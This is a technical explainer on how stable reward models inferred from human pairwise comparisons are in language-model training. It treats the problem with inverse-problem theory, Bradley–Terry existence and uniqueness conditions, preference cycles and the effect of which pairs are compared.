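# How stable are rewards inferred from human comparisons? Preference learning as an ill-posed inverse problem

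## What does it mean to infer a reward from comparisons, and in what sense is it an inverse problem?

Preference learning, a part of statistics and machine learning, estimates how highly people value things from the choices they make between them. Its early models described how people tell sensory stimuli apart and choose between means of city transport (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Today a major use is training large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. An annotator, either a person or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A program then gives every answer a number, called its reward, which is higher for more preferred answers. The language model learns to write answers with high rewards.

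We infer the reward, which nobody observes, from a finite set of choices, some of them careless or mistaken. A slightly different set might have led to a different reward, and so to a model that behaves differently. Stability concerns how much difference a small change in the data can make. Mathematicians study such questions in the theory of inverse problems, and much of that theory carries over to rewards.

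### Fitting a reward model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into four stages. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained language model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons, each recording which of two answers an annotator preferred, and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-reward answers, while penalizing it for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

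The reward model is usually a language model with its last step changed to output a number. In the standard design, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) takes in the prompt and the answer, and its output at the final token is the reward. *RRC* (2026) contrasts such "discriminative" reward models, which output only a number, with "generative" ones, which write out a judgement in words. The theory of stability mostly covers the discriminative kind.

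To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how people choose. The one that dominates current practice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

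The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A wins 50% of the time when the reward gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 99% when it is 4.6. If A wins with probability $p$, inverting the formula gives the reward gap as the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Fitting means looking for the reward under which the recorded choices are most probable. For $n$ comparisons, with $x_i$ the prompt, $y_i^+$ the winning answer and $y_i^-$ the losing one, that reward maximizes the log-likelihood

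$$L(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big).$$

Suppose A wins 90 of 100 comparisons with B, and let $d$ be A's reward minus B's. The log-likelihood is $90\log\sigma(d) + 10\log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope, $90 - 100\,\sigma(d)$, is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.9$, so the best-fitting gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. When a neural network computes the rewards for thousands of different answers, no such formula is available, so a computer adjusts the network step by step to increase the log-likelihood.

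These formulas depend only on the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 2.2 and 0 fit the hundred choices exactly as well as rewards of 102.2 and 100. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that one can even add a different constant for every prompt without changing the probability of any choice between answers to the same prompt. So we can't tell from the comparisons whether any answer is good in an absolute sense, or whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

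Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model itself to the comparisons. It rests on a piece of algebra. Call the language model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ its policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the policy it started from. If training maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the two policies, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Let $m(y)$ be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of answer $y$, that is, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Solving for the reward gap then gives

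$$\text{gap between } y \text{ and } y' = \beta\,\log\frac{m(y)}{m(y')},$$

and DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood in place of the gap. The data and the likelihood are the same as before, so a policy trained this way carries an implicit reward, and questions about the stability of an inferred reward apply to it too.

### The forward map and its inverse

An inverse problem involves inferring causes from their effects. For example, we can use physics to predict how heat will spread through a metal bar from a known starting temperature. Working out the starting temperature from the final one is the inverse problem, and is much harder because the spreading erases detail. The rule that leads from cause to effect is called the forward map.

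For preferences, the forward map goes from rewards to choice probabilities. If three answers have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the best beats the middle one 73% of the time, the middle one beats the worst equally often, and the best beats the worst 88% of the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the map more simply in log-odds as $\ell = Br$, where $r$ lists the rewards, $\ell$ lists the log-odds of the compared pairs, and $B$ is a matrix with one row per pair, holding a 1 for one answer, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. In this example, $\ell$ is (1, 1, 2). Inference runs the map backwards, from $\ell$ to $r$.

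In practice, we have to estimate $\ell$ from counts. Ninety wins in a hundred comparisons give an estimated win probability of 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, the estimated gap is 2.2, with a standard error of 0.33. The data therefore contain sampling error even if every annotator is honest and attentive.

Reward-learning researchers rarely describe their work as solving an inverse problem. Zeng and colleagues, writing for signal-processing engineers, do compare learning a preference model to reconstructing a signal from measurements, and call both inverse problems. Much of the connection is therefore an interpretation. The theorems relevant to stability come mostly from statistics and machine learning, where they are usually described in other terms, such as identifiability and sample complexity.

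What the inverse-problem view contributes is a checklist. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed three conditions for a problem to be well-posed, and a problem that fails any of them is ill-posed:

1. Existence: for the given data there is a solution.
2. Uniqueness: there is only one.
3. Stability: the solution depends continuously on the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution.

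Each of these conditions can fail for rewards. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 73%. Each reward gap would have to be about 1, but the gaps around a loop must add up to zero, so no reward reproduces those probabilities. Uniqueness fails because of the free constant, but this is harmless, since we can set the reward of a reference answer to zero. It fails more seriously if the answers in one group are never compared with those in another.

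A unique solution can still be unstable. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that even when the utility is unique, a sequence of utilities can agree with larger and larger sets of choices and still converge to the wrong one. Proving uniqueness is therefore not enough, although economists, who have inferred utilities from choices for decades, often treat it as the goal. In the paper's setting, unlike in Bradley–Terry, choices reveal only which option is better, not by how much. Its main results avoid the problem because the options are monetary payoffs and people prefer more money to less, whereas answers to a prompt have no such agreed direction of improvement.

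### Two nearly parallel lines

Even a problem that meets all three conditions can be useless in practice. Consider

$$x + y = 2, \qquad x + 1.001\,y = 2.001.$$

The solution is $x = 1$, $y = 1$. If 2.001 is changed to 2.002, subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.001\,y = 0.002$, so the solution jumps to $x = 0$, $y = 2$. The equations describe two lines that almost coincide, so shifting one slightly moves their intersection a long way.

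The condition number says how bad this can get. Write the system as $Au = b$, where $A$ is the matrix of coefficients, $u$ holds the unknowns and $b$ the data. An error $\delta b$ in the data produces an error $\delta u = A^{-1}\delta b$ in the solution, which is at most $\|A^{-1}\|$ times as long as $\delta b$. Also $\|b\| \le \|A\|\,\|u\|$. Li (2026), who applies Hadamard's conditions to social science in *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences*, combines the two inequalities into

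$$\frac{\|\delta u\|}{\|u\|} \le \kappa(A)\,\frac{\|\delta b\|}{\|b\|}, \qquad \kappa(A) = \|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\|.$$

For the two lines, $\kappa$ is about 4,000. Changing 2.001 to 2.002 changes the data vector by about 0.035% of its length and moves the solution by 100% of its length, a magnification of roughly 2,800. The worst case is a change spread over both equations. Setting the right-hand sides to 1.9995 and 2.0015 moves the solution just as far with a smaller change in the data, and the magnification reaches 4,000.

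Suppose a reward gives weight $x$ to an answer's thoroughness and weight $y$ to its length, and annotators judge two pairs of answers. In both pairs the preferred answer leads by one unit of thoroughness, and it leads by one unit of length in the first pair and 1.001 units in the second. If the log-odds of the annotators' choices are 2 and 2.001, then $x + y = 2$ and $x + 1.001y = 2.001$, so the weights are (1, 1) and thoroughness and length count equally. If the second log-odds is 2.002 instead, the weights are (0, 2) and only length counts. That increase raises the preferred answer's winning percentage by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and annotators would have to judge the pair about ten million times before sampling error shrank to that size. Yet for a new pair, in which one answer is a unit more thorough and a unit shorter than the other, the weights (1, 1) predict an even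 split, while the weights (0, 2) give the more thorough answer a 12% chance of being preferred.

### Ill-posed or only ill-conditioned?

The two-line system has exactly one solution for every right-hand side, and the solution varies continuously with it, so the problem is well-posed by Hadamard's standard. It is also ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data can produce much larger errors in the solution. De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005), in *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*, note that this is the usual situation for linear problems with finitely many unknowns. If the solution to such a problem is unique, it must depend continuously on the data, so any instability comes from poor conditioning.

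Much the same holds for the Bradley–Terry model. If there are finitely many answers, all linked through chains of comparisons, and the rewards stay within a fixed bound with one of them set to zero, then the forward map from rewards to probabilities is continuous and one-to-one on a closed and bounded domain. By a standard theorem, its inverse is also continuous. The bound matters because the gap between two rewards grows without limit as the preference between them approaches unanimity. For a fixed, finite set of answers, reward inference is therefore ill-posed in the strict sense only where existence or uniqueness fails. Otherwise the issue is conditioning, which is a matter of degree.

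Many authors use "ill-posed" more loosely. Abhishake, Helin and Mücke (2023), in the survey *Statistical inverse learning problems with random observations*, call a problem ill-posed if it lacks a unique solution or is sensitive to noise, and Li calls a badly conditioned system "practically ill-posed". The strict distinction between ill-posed and ill-conditioned problems is still useful because they need different remedies. Collecting more judgements of the same pairs reduces the error in the data, so it will eventually overcome ill-conditioning, though slowly. But if no comparison connects two groups of answers, more judgements of the same pairs cannot determine how the rewards of one group compare with those of the other.

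The problem becomes strictly ill-posed again when there are infinitely many unknowns. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of infinitely many features of an answer, and the $k$-th feature varies from answer to answer by only about $1/k$. An error of 1 in the weight on the thousandth feature then shifts the predicted gaps by about 0.001, and the same error on the millionth shifts them by about 0.000001. So however closely the predicted gaps must match the data, some set of weights meets that requirement and is still a full unit away from the true weights. The condition number is about $K$ when only the first $K$ features are used, so it has no finite bound when all of them are, and Hadamard's third condition fails.

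De Vito and colleagues find this structure in kernel least squares, a family of learning methods that can use infinitely many features implicitly. The learner solves only a finite problem, which a computer can make stable. But the ideal problem, which the learner would face if it knew the whole probability distribution, is in general ill-posed. Jalnapurkar (2014) offers an intuition for why in *Learning a regression function via Tikhonov regularization*. Data give good estimates of averages over regions, but recovering the function from those averages is loosely a matter of differentiation. Differentiation is not a continuous operation, because a ripple a thousandth of a unit high can be arbitrarily steep if it is narrow enough. Both papers restore stability with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights.

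Both are about predicting numbers with a squared-error loss, so applying the result to comparisons is an analogy. It seems a fair one, since the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood behaves like a weighted sum of squares near its maximum. A real reward model has a finite number of parameters, so it is never ill-posed in this particular way. But it may have billions, and the infinite case shows how conditioning can worsen as features are added.

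### Recovering the reward or predicting the choice

The wrong weights in these examples predict the observed data almost perfectly. The solution (0, 2) gives 2 and 2.002, where the original data were 2 and 2.001. The data determine the sum $x + y$ very precisely but barely constrain the difference $x - y$. Only the sum matters for pairs in which thoroughness and length rise together.

Let $f$ be the function that the learner finds, $f^\dagger$ the ideal solution and $A$ the forward map. De Vito and colleagues distinguish the reconstruction error $\|f - f^\dagger\|$, which measures how far $f$ is from the ideal solution, from the residual $\|Af - Af^\dagger\|$, which measures how far off the predictions are. A small reconstruction error guarantees a small residual, but the reverse doesn't hold, so a learning method can predict well on an ill-posed problem without recovering the unknown accurately.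 Research on inverse problems traditionally focuses on reconstruction error, while learning theory mostly focuses on the residual because, for squared error, the squared residual is exactly the amount by which the learner's expected loss exceeds the best achievable.

A learned reward can also be close to its target while the choice probabilities it predicts are inaccurate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained reward models on synthetic choices. In one condition the choices followed a Bradley–Terry model. In the other they followed probabilities that no reward can reproduce, chosen so that the best-fitting reward was the same in both. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was close to that target in both conditions, with typical errors of 0.10 and 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the predicted choice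 probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the Bradley–Terry condition and 6.6 in the other. More data would not close that gap, because the model cannot represent the probabilities in the second condition.

Which error matters depends on how the reward is used. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, a common measure of a reward model's quality, measures prediction, and it can stay high while the reward varies widely in directions that the data barely constrain. Reinforcement learning then applies the reward to answers that nobody compared. Zhao gives the example of an annotator who prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The choice doesn't show how much the annotator valued caution or concision, or which of two longer answers they would prefer. For reinforcement learning, the reward model has to get the differences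 in reward right between answers that the trained language model might give. This takes more than predicting preferences on familiar pairs, but it doesn't require recovering every parameter, because many settings of a neural network's parameters compute the same function.

### What can change

Asking whether a reward is stable requires specifying what changes. The pair of answers in which one won 90 of 100 comparisons is enough to illustrate five kinds of change.

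| Change | Wins and losses | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90–10 | 2.20 |
| Removal of one loss | 90–9 | 2.30 |
| Flip of one win into a loss | 89–11 | 2.09 |
| Addition of ten losses | 90–20 | 1.50 |
| Different annotators, who split 80–20 | 80–20 | 1.39 |
| Same choices, but annotators lean towards the answer they see first | 90–10 | 1.20 |

Removing comparisons mimics chance variation in which comparisons were collected. A label flip, which reverses the recorded winner, may be an honest mistake or sabotage, and an outsider who can submit votes can add comparisons. Deliberate flips and additions both count as poisoning. On this pair, one removal or one flip moves the reward gap by about 0.1, only a third of its standard error. The effect is this small because the pair has a hundred judgements. Where annotators judge each pair only once, an answer's reward depends on many other comparisons,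 and how much a change in the data is magnified depends on how those comparisons connect the answers.

All of these are changes to the training data or to how it is interpreted. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar phrase for a different problem, in which a trained reward model reverses its preference when someone rewords its input without changing the meaning.

The last row of the table leaves the data alone and changes the assumed choice model. Xing replaces the Bradley–Terry rule with

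$$\text{log-odds} = \eta + \beta \times \text{gap},$$

where $\eta$ is a default lean, for instance towards whichever answer comes first, and $\beta$ is the attention that the annotator gives to the difference (it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO). If the winner always came first and the lean was worth 1, then log-odds of 2.2 leave a true gap of 1.2. If there was no lean but annotators gave the question only half the attention that Bradley–Terry presumes, the true gap is 4.4. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate reward, attention and lean. So an error of this kind is a failure of uniqueness, and it survives any number of further choices made in the same way.

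## When does a best-fitting reward exist, and when is it unique?

Even if annotators choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a finite record of their choices may have no best-fitting reward. Suppose A beats B in 9 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in all 10. The best-fitting gap between A and B is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. For the gap $d$ between B and C, the log-likelihood is $10\log\sigma(d)$, which equals −0.49 at $d=3$, −0.07 at $d=5$ and −0.0005 at $d=10$. A larger gap always fits better, because the log-likelihood keeps rising towards zero without reaching it, so C's reward diverges to minus infinity.

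If one B–C label is flipped, the record becomes 9–1 and the gap drops from infinity to 2.2. On the pair with a hundred comparisons, one flip moved the gap by only 0.1.

When no best-fitting reward exists, a fitting program may give no warning. It returns some large number that depends on when it stopped. Butler and Whelan (2000) remark in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that an iterative fit usually reaches its step limit because some of the estimates do not exist.

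### The Zermelo–Ford condition

Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 showed that a finite best fit exists, and is unique up to an added constant, if and only if, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. In the example, the split into {A, B} and {C} violates this condition because C never won.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose one group of items never lost to the rest. Adding 1 to all its rewards leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and makes every recorded result between the groups more probable. Adding another 1 improves the fit again, so there is no best fit. (If the groups were never compared, adding 1 changes nothing, so a best fit would not be unique.) When every split has wins in both directions, moving any two groups far apart makes some recorded win nearly impossible, and the log-likelihood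 falls without limit. The log-likelihood is also strictly concave once the constant is fixed, so it has exactly one maximum. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the same condition applies whether the constant is fixed by making the rewards sum to zero or by giving one reference item a reward of zero.

One can also draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. The condition then requires a route along the arrows from each item to every other. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) call this property strong connection in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*. The condition holds if chains of compared pairs link all the items and each item in a compared pair has beaten the other at least once. It fails if even one item is undefeated or winless. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized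 Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, gives the example of the 2008 National Football League season, which has no finite Bradley–Terry fit because the Detroit Lions did not win a game.

Part of the reward may still be recoverable when the condition fails. Butler and Whelan sort pairs of items by the routes between them. If arrows lead both ways, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and can be estimated as usual. If they lead only one way, it is 0 or 1, depending on the direction. If they lead neither way, any probability fits equally well. In the example, the A–B gap of 2.2 can therefore still be estimated, and only the probabilities for comparisons with C go to 0 or 1. A pair can have no route in either direction even when chains of comparisons link all the items. If X has beaten Y and Z once each and there are no other comparisons, the data don't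 show whether Y is better than Z.

When annotators compare two answers to a prompt only once, the losing answer has no wins. If every answer had its own free reward, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards would therefore be infinite for every prompt. A reward model can avoid this because it computes all its rewards from shared parameters. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Butler and Whelan take the relevant condition from the theory of logistic regression. No finite fit exists if some set of weights scores the winner at least as high as the loser in every comparison, and strictly higher in at least one. Statisticians call this separation. For example, if length is the only feature and the longer answer always won, the best-fitting weight on length is infinite, but a single win for a shorter answer would make it finite.

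A neural network that can rank every training pair correctly also has no best-fitting reward, since doubling its outputs would always raise the likelihood. The size of its rewards then depends on when training stops, or on a penalty for large values.

### Planning for existence

One can check the Zermelo–Ford condition only after collecting the comparisons. For planning, Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give a sufficient condition that applies to any pattern of compared pairs. It uses the information matrix, which here has the entry $-w_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ for items $i$ and $j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that involve this pair and $p_{ij}$ is the true probability that $i$ wins. The diagonal entries make each row sum to zero. The smallest eigenvalue is zero, because adding a constant to all rewards changes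 nothing. The second smallest, $\lambda_2$, is small if only a few comparisons link two groups of items, or if the preferences between the groups are close to unanimous. For $d$ items and $n$ comparisons, the theorem is that

$$\lambda_2 \ge \frac{2\log d}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{no finite, unique fit}) \le \frac{2}{\sqrt d}.$$

Suppose every pair of 100 chatbots is compared once, for a total of 4,950 comparisons. If no true preference is more lopsided than about 90 to 10, the inequality holds and the chance of failure is at most 20%. This bound is loose, and it gets looser with fewer items. It rises to 63% for ten answers to one prompt and to 100% for four answers, which guarantees nothing. The condition also depends on the true rewards, which a planner has to guess.

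### What comparisons leave undetermined

The free constant is the mildest failure of uniqueness, and several others have the same form. Each group of items that no comparison links to the rest has its own free constant. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, a dataset with 10,000 prompts has at least 10,000 separate groups. The per-prompt constant that Zhao described is therefore a special case of the non-uniqueness caused by an unconnected comparison graph.

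These constants do not change the best policy under the usual training objective, because a constant shared by all answers to a prompt cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. But they matter when a developer discards every answer with a reward below some threshold, because the same threshold is then stricter for some prompts than for others.

Unconnected groups within one prompt are worse. Suppose annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, and the fitted reward is 2.2 higher for A than for B and 0.4 higher for C than for D. Either A or C could be the best answer, and the policy depends on which. A single comparison between A and C would connect the groups but would not produce a finite gap between them, because the Zermelo–Ford condition requires each group to win at least once against the other. A neural network will still output definite rewards for all four answers,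 but the gap between the groups will depend on how the network generalizes, and the data contain no comparisons to check it against.

The features of the compared answers can leave other directions undetermined. If both answers in every pair are in the same language, the weight on language cancels out of every gap, and any value fits the data equally well. Combinations of features can cancel too. In the earlier example of two nearly parallel lines, thoroughness and length rose almost in step. If they rise exactly in step, only the sum of their weights affects the likelihood, so the weights (1, 1), (0, 2) and (5, −3) all fit equally well. With 1,000 features and 600 comparisons, there are at least 400 independent ways to change the weights without changing any fitted gap. These undetermined directions become a problem when reinforcement learning produces answers that differ along them.

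A model that also learns a variance has one more ambiguity. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that output a standard deviation $s$ along with the reward $r$, as a way to represent disagreement among annotators. The value of an answer follows a normal distribution, and

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

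where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution function. Multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by the same positive number leaves the fraction unchanged. Rewards of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict that A wins 76% of the time, and so do rewards of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

If annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt. Unlike an added constant, the multiplier affects training, because multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as making the penalty for moving away from the starting policy ten times weaker. Fang and colleagues prove that both $r$ and $s$ can be determined with extra labels that record whether an answer clears each of two fixed quality thresholds.

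### When no reward fits exactly

A best fit can be finite and unique and still fit the data badly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 7 of 10 comparisons. However we split the three items into two groups, each group has wins over the other, so the Zermelo–Ford condition holds. But an exact fit needs reward gaps equal to the log-odds, and reward gaps must sum to zero around the loop, while the log-odds are 0.85 each and sum to 2.54. Xing proves that on a connected comparison graph, an exact fit exists whenever the log-odds sum to zero around every loop.

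Such loops can arise even when every annotator is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people. One ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced a way to measure the inconsistency, now known as HodgeRank. It splits a table of pairwise preferences into a consistent part, which some set of rewards reproduces exactly, and a cyclic part, made up of preferences that go around in loops. For example, if the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C, their sum around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is $1 + 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the cyclic part divides this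 sum evenly, giving 0.5 each for A over B, B over C and C over A. Subtracting it leaves log-odds of 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C, which match rewards of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C.

The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares, 1.5 for the consistent part and 0.75 for the cyclic part, add up to the original log-odds' 2.25. No reward can express the cyclic part, which is a third of that total. When pairs have unequal counts or are missing, the consistent part comes from a least-squares fit that weights each pair by its number of comparisons, and the residual is the cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the residual with any ranking, as a "certificate of reliability".

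They also divide the cyclic part in two. The first part is inconsistency within triangles, which are sets of three items where annotators compared all three pairs. If the inconsistent triangles mostly join items of similar quality, the order of neighbours is doubtful, but the coarse ranking can still be sound. The second part is inconsistency around longer loops when every triangle is consistent. It can exist only when some pairs were not compared, because if annotators compared every pair and every triangle is consistent, the whole set of comparisons is consistent.

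Real counts almost never sum to exactly zero around a loop, even if the Bradley–Terry model is true, because of sampling error. So the cyclic part is evidence against the model only if it is larger than chance would produce. Xing ran this check on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models, and found a cyclic part larger than sampling noise could explain. The votes compare whole models over many prompts, so the result doesn't apply directly to answers to a single prompt, but it does mean that we can't assume that an exact reward exists.

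Pukdee and colleagues show that an exact reward always exists if the winning answers come from one source and the losing answers come independently from another. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second. For example, if the winning source is a strong model that writes some answer 20% of the time, and the losing source is a weak model that writes it 5% of the time, the answer's reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A dataset built this way always satisfies the Bradley–Terry model, but the reward measures which source an answer probably came from.

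### The closest fit depends on which pairs annotators compared

When there is no exact reward, fitting still returns something. Let $w_{ij}$ again be the share of comparisons between items $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}$ the true probability that $i$ wins. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the average loss (the negative of the log-likelihood per comparison) equals

$$\text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\, D\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)\big), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

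$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities for one pair. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. So fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. If some reward makes every term zero, the weights don't affect the fit as long as they are all positive. If no reward does, the weights determine how the error is distributed across pairs.

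Near an even split, $D$ is about one eighth of the squared error in the log-odds, so the Bradley–Terry fit almost coincides with HodgeRank's weighted least squares. The two differ when preferences are strong. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that a Bradley–Terry fit may not recover the consistent part even when the design is perfectly balanced. For example, if the log-odds are 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 0 for A over C (probabilities of about 95%, 95% and 50%), HodgeRank puts neighbouring items 1 apart, while the Bradley–Terry fit puts them 0.67 apart.

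The weights have a much larger effect on the 70% cycle. At the best fit, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which gives equations that one can solve for the rewards:

| Relative number of comparisons (A–B, B–C, C–A) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 1, 10, 1 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 1, 1, 10 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

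Equal sampling gives equal rewards. Sampling A–B ten times as often gives A a lead over B of about 0.71, close to the true log-odds of 0.85 for that pair, but the model fits the other pairs worse. It predicts that C beats A only 41% of the time instead of 70%. Every row has the same annotators, the same preferences and unlimited data, yet changing how often each pair is sampled can give any of the three answers the highest reward.

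Even when all pairs are sampled equally often, the fitted ranking can contradict majority preferences. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A's average win rate is then 55%, while B's is 67.5%. With equal sampling the fit orders items by average win rate, so B's reward ends up 0.36 above A's. Xing constructs a similar reversal from uneven attention, with annotators who notice the difference between B and C ten times as well as the difference between A and C. In that example, the majority favours the truly better answer in every pair, but the fitted ranking is still wrong.

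In practice, the compared answers often come from a language model, and Munos and colleagues study the case where a policy $\pi$ generates both answers independently. They show that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward reproduces each answer's average win rate against $\pi$. If the reward gets some pair wrong, making one of the two answers more common changes the true and predicted averages by different amounts, so the old reward no longer fits. Hence, whenever the preferences are not exactly Bradley–Terry, there is another policy, able to write the same answers, whose data would lead to a different reward. For example, a policy that writes A and B ten times as often as C produces exactly the frequencies in the second row of the table. A developer who collects new comparisons from a partly trained model may therefore see the reward change even though nobody's preferences have changed.

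Munos and colleagues propose training a model that takes in two answers and outputs the probability that the first beats the second. In principle this removes the dependence on sampling, because such a model can represent a cycle. But it leaves no single reward to maximize, so they look for a policy that no other policy beats on average.

A misfit can also occur when preferences are consistent. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that direct preference optimization has the same dependence on pair frequencies even when annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model perfectly. This happens because a real language model cannot represent every possible policy, so its implicit reward may be unable to match the true one.

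In their example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy starts out uniform. Its single parameter raises the probability of A while lowering that of B, so the implicit rewards of A, B and C are always $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, the best fit matches their true gap of 1 by setting $\alpha$ close to 1, which ranks B, the best answer, last. The trained policy then produces B less often than before, and the average true reward of its answers falls. With balanced comparisons, $\alpha$ is negative and B ranks first. Solving for $\alpha = 0$ shows that the order of A and B reverses once A–C comparisons are about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. A large language model has far more parameters, but Gopalan and colleagues argue that it still has far too few to express every reward over all possible prompts and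 answers.

One response is to choose the weights deliberately. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its target as the scores whose differences are closest to the log-odds of all pairs, weighting every pair equally however often people compared it. This target is well defined whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, and it doesn't depend on sampling frequencies, but it still depends on which items are included. If we add a near-copy of C to the 70% cycle as a fourth answer, B usually beats both versions of C, while A usually loses to both. Equal weighting then puts B 0.42 above A, although annotators still prefer A to B 70% of the time.

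## How does the choice of compared pairs magnify errors?

Even if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and a unique best fit exists, their choices contain sampling error. The comparison graph determines how much that error affects each estimated reward gap. For example, with 900 comparisons of ten answers, the standard error of the gap between two particular answers can be 0.2 or 0.6, depending only on which pairs the annotators judge.

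### The information matrix as a network

Suppose annotators compare items $i$ and $j$ in $n_{ij}$ comparisons and $i$ wins $W$ of them. As in the earlier example with 90 wins, the log-likelihood of a gap $d$ has the slope $W - n_{ij}\,\sigma(d)$. As $d$ increases, the slope falls at the rate

$$c_{ij} = n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}),$$

where $p_{ij}=\sigma(d)$ is the probability that $i$ wins. The larger $c_{ij}$ is, the more sharply the log-likelihood peaks, and the more precisely the data determine the gap. For a pair that has no other comparisons to help it, the variance of the estimated gap is about $1/c_{ij}$. The pair that split 90–10 has $c = 100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 9$, which gives the standard error of 0.33 found earlier. An even split would give $c = 25$ and a standard error of 0.2, because lopsided pairs carry less information per comparison.

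With many items, the curvatures of the separate pairs add up. If the rewards move away from the best fit by amounts $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the log-likelihood falls by about half of

$$v^\top H v = \sum_{\text{pairs}} c_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2 .$$

The matrix $H$ is the information matrix that Bong and Rinaldo use, multiplied by the total number of comparisons, so its entry for items $i$ and $j$ is $-c_{ij}$. If annotators judge A against B and B against C a hundred times each, with nearly even splits, then

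$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & -25 & 0 \\ -25 & 50 & -25 \\ 0 & -25 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Mathematicians call a matrix of this form a weighted graph Laplacian. It describes the comparison graph, with each link weighted by $c_{ij}$.

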